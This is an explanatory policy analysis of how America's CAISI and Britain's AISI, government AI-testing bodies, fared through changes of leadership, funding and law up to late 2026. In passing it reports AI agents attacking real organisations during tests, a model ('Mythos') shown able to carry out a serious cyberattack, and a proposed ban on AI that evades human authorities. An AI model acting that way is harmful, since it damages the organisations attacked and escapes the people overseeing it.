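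The center's funding didn't change either. FedScoop reported that it received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two. The new government was therefore giving the center the same amount to test the models of 2026 as Biden's government had given it to test those of 2024.

### The directors

| Director | Time in post | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president |
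| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | The White House removed him |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Acting director since July 2026 | Still acting in November |

The White House abruptly asked Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to resign, and some officials thought this stemmed from the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. If they were right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. This is a serious problem for a body that recruits from a handful of developers. Candidates can sell shares to remove a financial conflict, but they can't change where they used to work, and they can't know when they join a developer which companies a future president will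 dislike.

Fall had a more conventional government career. He had worked at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that he was leaving but gave no reason (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

His replacement, Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was also the director of NIST, so he had to run the center alongside a much larger agency. An acting director can keep tests going but will find it harder to promise a developer how the government will treat its secrets in two years, or to persuade a researcher to accept a four-year appointment. These changes may have done little harm to the center's knowledge of AI models, because the technical staff hold most of it. Its relationships with developers'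 senior executives were more at risk, because those executives would have had to deal with a new head three times between April and July.

### Tests without reports

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's new order on advanced AI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order had assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency to design classified tests. Some officials complained that this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

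The halt has two plausible explanations, and both could be true. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help an attacker or reveal what the government knows, and Mythos had made both risks more pressing. Some officials also saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal, some of whom may have been on the losing side. A purely temporary halt should have ended once the new process was running, but the reports were still missing in November.

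The White House had earlier told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and for a time the public had no official page describing the center's access to their models. The agreements and the access apparently continued, since Financial Express still named all three companies in July among those whose unreleased models CAISI examined.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reports were one of the few ways they could judge what the $10 million was buying. The halt also left CAISI's supporters without recent public work to cite when they asked for more money.

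Losing influence may matter more than losing the reports. Transformer's account of the June export controls on Anthropic partly shows what CAISI contributed to them. CAISI staff seem to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with the company. But the decision emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations appear to have made little difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

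This is a difficult case for the view that testing teams are valuable mainly for their expertise. The department that issued the order had trained staff, recent access to the right model and a test completed in time. Keeping the staff had preserved the government's ability to get advice, but could not ensure that senior officials would act on it.

### What research on civil servants predicts

In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled why officials become experts. In their model, officials can acquire expertise that is useful only in government, but they have to give something up to do so, and their pay does not rise as a result.

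Gailmard and Patty distinguish "slackers", officials who don't care about policy, from "zealots", who do. Slackers have no reason to put effort into learning, but zealots may become experts in order to influence decisions. They will do so only if legislators will give experts some discretion, and if their jobs are secure enough for the effort to be worthwhile later. Legislators face a trade-off, because the officials who are willing to become experts tend to have strong views, which may differ from the legislators' own.

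A simplified version shows how influence and job security work together. Suppose an official values the chance to shape an important decision at 100 and puts the effort of learning what she needs to know at 30. If she has a 90 per cent chance of still being in her job when the decision comes, and a 50 per cent chance that her superiors will listen, the learning is worth 45 to her (0.9 × 0.5 × 100), so she makes the effort. If those chances fall to 60 and 40 per cent, it is worth only 24 and she doesn't, though neither fall alone would have changed her mind.

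CAISI offers its staff little job security or influence. New staff may face a one-year trial and an appointment of at most four years, and the events of June gave them reason to doubt that anyone would listen to them. If Gailmard and Patty are right, the people who care most about AI policy are likely to put less effort into learning how to be useful to the government, or to leave.

The model fits CAISI imperfectly, however, because other employers pay very well for most testing skills. A researcher there has good reason to keep learning how to break safeguards even if nobody in the White House reads the results. Political turmoil is more likely to damage knowledge that only the government values, such as which agency can act on a finding and how to explain it to a cabinet secretary. Outside demand for testing skills also makes it easier for a frustrated researcher to leave.

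The trade-off over strong views may help explain why the White House kept the center at a distance. People who accept a large pay cut to look for dangers in AI probably take those dangers seriously. An administration that worries more about slowing the industry may not want to give them much discretion, however skilled they are. Burns's removal could be an example, though hostility to Anthropic seems a more direct explanation.

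In a 2021 study, Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis examined personnel records for millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. The presidency changed party in 1993, 2001 and 2009. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially early in the new term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that executives one level down sometimes stayed longer, apparently because departures at the top improved their chances of promotion.

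A later study found much more stability among ordinary staff. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with presidents, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. However, procurement officers who stayed performed worse under a president from the other party, with cost overruns on their contracts about 8 per cent higher than the average overrun. The study compared the same officers under different presidents, so the gap is unlikely to come simply from one party having worse officers. The researchers suggest that officials who disagree with their leaders are less motivated.

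These findings suggest that some of CAISI's senior career staff would leave early, that the team beneath them would be fairly stable, and that morale might fall somewhat. There is too little information to test this properly. Kelly left early, but she came from the White House and was not a typical career official. Christiano stayed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center "has experienced departures", but it is unclear who left or when. The team is so small that even a complete list of departures would be weak evidence about the effect of an election.

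The incentive to wait for promotion was probably weak at CAISI as well, because the administration filled the top job from outside the center each time. Neither study covers 2025, when a new president tried to shrink the federal workforce on a larger scale than in any transition in the data. In those earlier transitions, officials mostly chose for themselves whether to leave.

The timing is a bigger difficulty, because research on transitions predicts trouble at the start of a term, while CAISI's worst months began in April 2026. Mythos had just shown that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Powerful officials could leave AI testing to a small office in a standards agency while it seemed a technical matter, but several of them wanted to control it once it affected national security and the sale of major products. CAISI's position weakened at about the same time as its work became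 more important, without any change of party.

### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. In November the Associated Press cited two former officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals, as saying that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same arrangement.

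On the favourable reading, the people who make the decisions will finally listen to the center. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to the White House. The export-control episode supports this, since the testers' work had reached the department but had little effect on the outcome. Some people also hope a more prominent center would get more money.

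Kratsios's statements suggest that the White House had come to value testing more. In January 2026 he wanted the center to concentrate on standards, which he described as "what NIST is really good at". Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents followed, and by July he wanted the center to have more resources to recruit testers.

One objection to the arrangement is that the testers report to Cairncross, who had told the center to stop publishing. They may find it harder to put an unwelcome result in writing, let alone release it. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered findings to please the industry, as critics fear it could, but outsiders could not tell without published reports.

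Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks appointments like this turn the safety of AI models into a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An AI testing center that joined the force might gain influence over cyber policy but become less and less involved in other issues.

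The move could also weaken the team. Three people would be 15 per cent of a staff of 20, or 9 per cent of a staff of 33. The government would keep their knowledge, but their colleagues would see less of them, and the center already had no permanent director. Britain accepted a similar loss when Jade Leung divided her time between AISI and Downing Street. AISI continued to publish during that time, which suggests that a testing body can work closely with a head of government and still publish. But her role was public and had formal terms, and staff in an informal arrangement have much less to point to if someone asks them to change a report.

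By early December, little evidence supported the favourable reading. The center had neither a larger budget nor permission to resume its reports, although only two months had passed and Congress sets budgets once a year. The center's advice may have improved decisions in private. Meanwhile, the White House was relying on companies to arrange much of their own supervision. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that developers promised at a December meeting to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee was to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked what role government testing would play if companies hired their own evaluators.

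The center's second name change, by October 2026, is poor evidence for either reading because it seems to have changed only the vocabulary, whereas the June 2025 renaming came with a new mission. The White House had ordered the whole executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office also changed its name and that its existing programmes continued.

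### Money and a basis in law

OpenAI has been one of the center's more effective defenders. In early June 2026 it called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the center's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this, because security agencies might delay a release, and a developer might well prefer a civilian tester that it knows and that cannot block one. Even so, its support shows that a relationship begun under Biden had survived a change of president, a new mission and the removal of a director. OpenAI did not persuade the White House to let the reports resume.

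The center also has support from both parties in Congress. Obernolte argued in January that it would be unhealthy to have "every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". In June the House science committee voted unanimously for his bill to establish the center in law under what would be its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many specialists the center could hire.

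Several other proposals would affect the center.

| Proposal | Effect on government testing | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Gives the center a legal basis and authorises $20 million a year | Approved by the House science committee |
| Great American AI Act | Gives the center a legal basis and authorises $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | Draft, since divided into separate bills |
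| FRONTIER Act | Makes the largest developers use licensed independent evaluators | Before the House, with changes under discussion |
| American AI Security Act | Makes developers submit models to the NSA before release | Introduced in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Creates a NIST-led process to test and verify models | Proposed in Senator Mark Warner's AI framework |

The Great American AI Act began as a draft of almost 270 pages by Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). It covered so many subjects that as many as eight committees might have had to examine it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into eleven bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At that point, Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

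The November elections shortened Obernolte's timetable. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In late November he still hoped the House would approve a version with $100 million a year for the center before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

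The change in Congress could help the center in other ways. Committee chairs can demand documents and call witnesses, so Democrats will be able to press much harder for the unpublished assessments than they could in August. Warner, who may lead the Senate intelligence committee, wants NIST to run AI model testing. But some newly elected members prefer a new safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any law would also normally need Trump's signature.

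The American AI Security Act would move the main testing work from CAISI to the NSA. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA would need enough skilled testers to finish on time, and CAISI's staff would be obvious recruits. The team's knowledge might survive such a move better than the team itself, since some members may not want to work for an intelligence agency.

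A law establishing CAISI would stop a president from abolishing the center by order, but it would not guarantee funding. An authorisation only sets a spending limit, and Congress must appropriate the money separately, so a bill that authorised $100 million a year could still leave the center with $10 million. A legal basis also does not fully protect an agency. The Trump administration dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID in 2025 even though it had one.

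To prevent a repeat of what went wrong in 2026, Congress could give the director a fixed term, require the center to publish its findings unless they would endanger security, and make officials consult it before restricting a model. Even then, a president could ignore the center's advice.

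## Changes of government in the United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in November 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour Party won power in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026. AISI kept testing models and publishing results through both changes of prime minister, and its staff grew. Ministers changed its name, its parent department and part of its remit without passing a law.

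### From Sunak to Starmer

AISI was eight months old at the 2024 election and had just over 30 technical researchers. In its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under Sunak had promised to keep AISI's annual funding at the 2024/25 level until the end of the decade, though a new government was free to ignore this. The promise also depended on AISI showing that it still needed that much.

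Labour kept the institute and the people who ran it. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer under Sunak, still held the post when Ilott and Leung reviewed AISI's first year that November, and Ian Hogarth was still its chair.

Ministers' tone changed more than the organisation did. Sunak's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Her Labour successor, Kyle, said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. The founding paper already contained a similar argument, that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it. Kyle also assured companies that the tests were not a barrier to selling their products, which had also been true under Sunak.

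### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". But the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and introduced a team to work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child sexual abuse images. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's team had "always focussed on".

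Kyle's statement about bias conflicts with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms that AISI would probably test for, and suggested tools for finding bias in training data. The paper did not list freedom of speech, and the nearest items were disinformation and effects on democracy, so Kyle was ruling out a subject that nobody had formally given to AISI. His disclaimer may have helped with the Trump administration, whose commerce secretary complained a few months later about censorship under the guise of national security.

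The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which it published under the new name, lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control were all priorities in 2023. Human influence covers manipulation and persuasion, which the founding paper had put under societal impacts. Kyle was therefore roughly right about most of the technical work, but he was wrong about the remit, because bias and discrimination are missing from the list.

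It is unclear how much AISI gave up, because the founding paper described plans and there is little public evidence of how much bias testing AISI had done by 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

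AISI took time to build the criminal misuse team, and was advertising for someone to lead the work in July 2025, five months after Kyle had announced it. But the team's early tests resembled AISI's existing work. Staff and other officials wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded the requests to make a larger set and put them to a variety of models. Another AI model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The tests used only text and one question at a time, so they could miss help that a criminal might get from a longer conversation. Still, AISI could apply its existing skills to a minister's new priority, which it could not have done with old test results.

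### The money and the periods it covers

AISI's published funding figures cover different periods, and two of them have no stated period at all.

| Amount | Period | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £100 million | From 2023 | Sunak's initial investment in AISI's predecessor |
| £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | One year's budget |
| £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | Labour's 2025 settlement, at £60 million a year |
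| £360 million | Not stated | Total government backing reported in May 2026 |
| £120 million | Not stated | Additional money announced in October 2026 |

Starmer's government gave AISI a long funding commitment but did not plan for the institute to grow. The £240 million looked like a large increase when the government announced it in June 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) counted AISI among the winners. That October, DSIT (2025) published yearly figures that showed a fall from £66 million to £60 million, then no increase for the rest of the decade. It said the money would "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise the annual budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research,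 from £184 million to £400 million.

DSIT described its figures as a guide, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have received more. AISI's *About* page still listed funding of £66 million a year in June 2026, two months into the first year of the lower allocation. The £240 million is the total of AISI's annual budgets for four later years. Mint later mentioned it alongside an annual budget of about £66 million, which could make the two look like separate grants.

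The £360 million figure, from the New York Times report in The Indian Express, is harder to explain. The first £100 million and the £240 million add up to £340 million, or £406 million with the £66 million. The £240 million and the £120 million do add up to £360 million, but this must be a coincidence, because the report appeared five months before the government announced the £120 million.

The government made that announcement on 24 October 2026, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. It also promised £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. If AISI receives the £120 million in equal parts over three years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. 10 Downing Street later described a £500 million Budget package for testing advanced AI and improving cyber defences. The £120 million is probably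 part of that package, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and removed several of Starmer's senior ministers, including the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. He kept Kanishka Narayan, who had been in his post since September 2025, and made him the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). Narayan could now raise AISI's findings with the prime minister and other senior ministers himself, without relying on a secretary of state.

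Two days later Burnham broke up DSIT. The UK government said responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, while a minister told the House of Lords that AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The difference may be small because the new office contains the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. Under either account, AISI would be much closer to Burnham than before.

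The decision to break up DSIT began inside the Cabinet Office, according to people who spoke to City AM for *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*. If they were right, AISI may have moved mainly because of an argument about how to organise Whitehall, with little attention to its record.

Lord Tarassenko warned that a new department would take 12 months to settle, the span of three generations of advanced AI models, and asked for assurances that AISI would not lose momentum. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government think tank thought the reorganisation was a mistake. She wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that this one divided Narayan's responsibilities between two departments. She was mainly concerned about AI policy across government.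 AISI's tests, at least, did not visibly slow down, since it began its large cyber exercise three days after the announcement.

AISI's duties have grown since then. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October Narayan said AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Burnham then included AISI in his plans for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, through the international standards it is to publish. Sunak's government had also expected AISI's research to lay the foundations for international rules, but Burnham has linked AISI to a specific agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact.

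The MPs on the business committee want a more definite plan. They asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, including cooperation on access to models, with milestones and the names of the ministers responsible (Society for Computers & Law). AISI's staff can judge which tests are technically sound, but getting governments to agree on them is a different job and takes time away from testing.

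### Why AISI survived both changes

Support from both main parties is the easiest explanation to document. A Conservative government founded AISI, a Labour government funded it until 2030, and Burnham added money within about three months of taking office. The cross-party business committee also praised AISI's expertise and wants it to continue alongside a new regulator. But this doesn't explain why both parties valued AISI.

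AISI's security mission may partly explain why it survived. Politicians who disagree about what counts as bias can still agree that the government should know whether a chatbot can help someone make anthrax. However, the only change of party came seven months before AISI got its new name. Hogarth said that AISI had focused on security from the start, so the mission could also explain its survival in 2024, but a similar mission did little to protect CAISI in 2026.

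Early funding of £100 million made AISI harder to dismiss as an experiment. By the time Labour took office, AISI had hired researchers, tested a model before release and published its first results, so the new ministers inherited a working team. However, CAISI's predecessor survived its first change of president with far less money, which suggests that the funding explains AISI's size better than its survival.

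The evidence that ministers found AISI useful comes mostly from 2026. They cited its Mythos findings in their April letter to businesses, and Burnham relied on its directors' letter in November. The £120 million came after months in which AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers may have wanted more of AISI's work, or they may have become alarmed and turned to a body that already existed. In either case, it was useful to them that AISI had a team ready to expand.

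Senior staff probably helped with the first handover. Leung and Hogarth could explain to Labour ministers what AISI did and why, and British civil servants normally stay in their jobs when the government changes. AISI's leadership had much less continuity in 2026. Adam Beaumont was interim director that spring, and by the middle of the year AISI was advertising for a permanent director to lead it jointly with a chief research officer. Burnham's government expanded AISI anyway. Narayan had been AI minister for ten months by then, and keeping him may have done more for continuity than any one AISI leader.

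None of these explanations has been tested rigorously, because neither Starmer nor Burnham came to office wanting to close AISI or limit its work. A future prime minister might regard its warnings as an obstacle to growth, or want to please an American president who sees them that way. AISI's closeness to Burnham could then count against it, since new leaders often drop projects they associate with their predecessors.

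### Plans to put AISI into law

When the £240 million was announced, AISI was a directorate, or internal division, of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. No law requires the government to keep it, so ministers could close it, merge it with another team or give it a different task without a vote in Parliament. Sunak created DSIT itself in 2023, and Burnham dissolved it only a little over three years later.

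AISI once seemed likely to become more independent. Osborne Clarke wrote in June 2025 that AISI would become an arm's length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, says the government also promised to make AISI a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Neither change had happened by the start of December 2026. The July 2026 move instead brought AISI closer to the centre of government.

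Labour's promised law on advanced AI has not appeared either. In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no sign of it under Burnham. In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", but he was discussing measures such as reporting AI incidents under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said his plans contained no new regulatory power and no timetable.

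A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted. It would ban AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading the human authorities in charge, and would let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build them (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's backing, which this one lacked when Sobel introduced it. The bill also targets developers and would do little for AISI's own security.

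The business committee's proposal for a separate regulator has a better chance of influencing a government bill. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Unless the bill also gave AISI a legal basis, Parliament could create a regulator that was protected by law but depended on a testing team ministers could still abolish.

### The British and American records compared

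The table sets AISI's record since July 2024 beside CAISI's since January 2025, when President Trump took office.

| Asset | United Kingdom | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Technical staff grew from over 30 to over 100 | Just over 20 staff in 2025; no reliable count from before the change of president |
| Leadership | Same chair throughout; three directors, and the chief scientist and chief technology officer left those posts in 2026 | First director left within weeks; the White House removed another after four days; an acting director since July 2026 |
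| Access | Continued through both changes, with interruptions in 2026 that began in the United States | Agreements with two developers survived, and three more developers joined |
| Publication | Continued under all three prime ministers, though many results stay private | Reports on models stopped in June 2026 and were still missing in November |
| Budget | £66 million in 2025/26, then a planned £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | $10 million a year, unchanged, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
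| Mission | Lost bias and gained criminal misuse; kept cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Lost the language of safety and fairness; kept cyberattacks and weapons, and gained resistance to foreign regulation |

AISI did clearly better than CAISI on funding and publication. The lack of a statute cannot explain the difference, because neither body has one. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* shows that Jay Obernolte was already trying to establish the American body through legislation in 2024, and he was still trying at the end of 2026. The quality of CAISI's work also seems unlikely to explain the difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations and a good reputation in both industry and government, but calls its funding precarious.

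How each country's leaders have used their power probably matters more. British ministers could also remove a director or stop AISI's reports, but so far they have had little reason to. Ministers may find unwelcome results harder to ignore now that AISI is close to the prime minister and its findings matter more politically.

The American record looks better only on model access. The developers whose models AISI most needs are American, so in 2026 its access was more vulnerable to decisions in the United States than to the change of prime minister in the United Kingdom.
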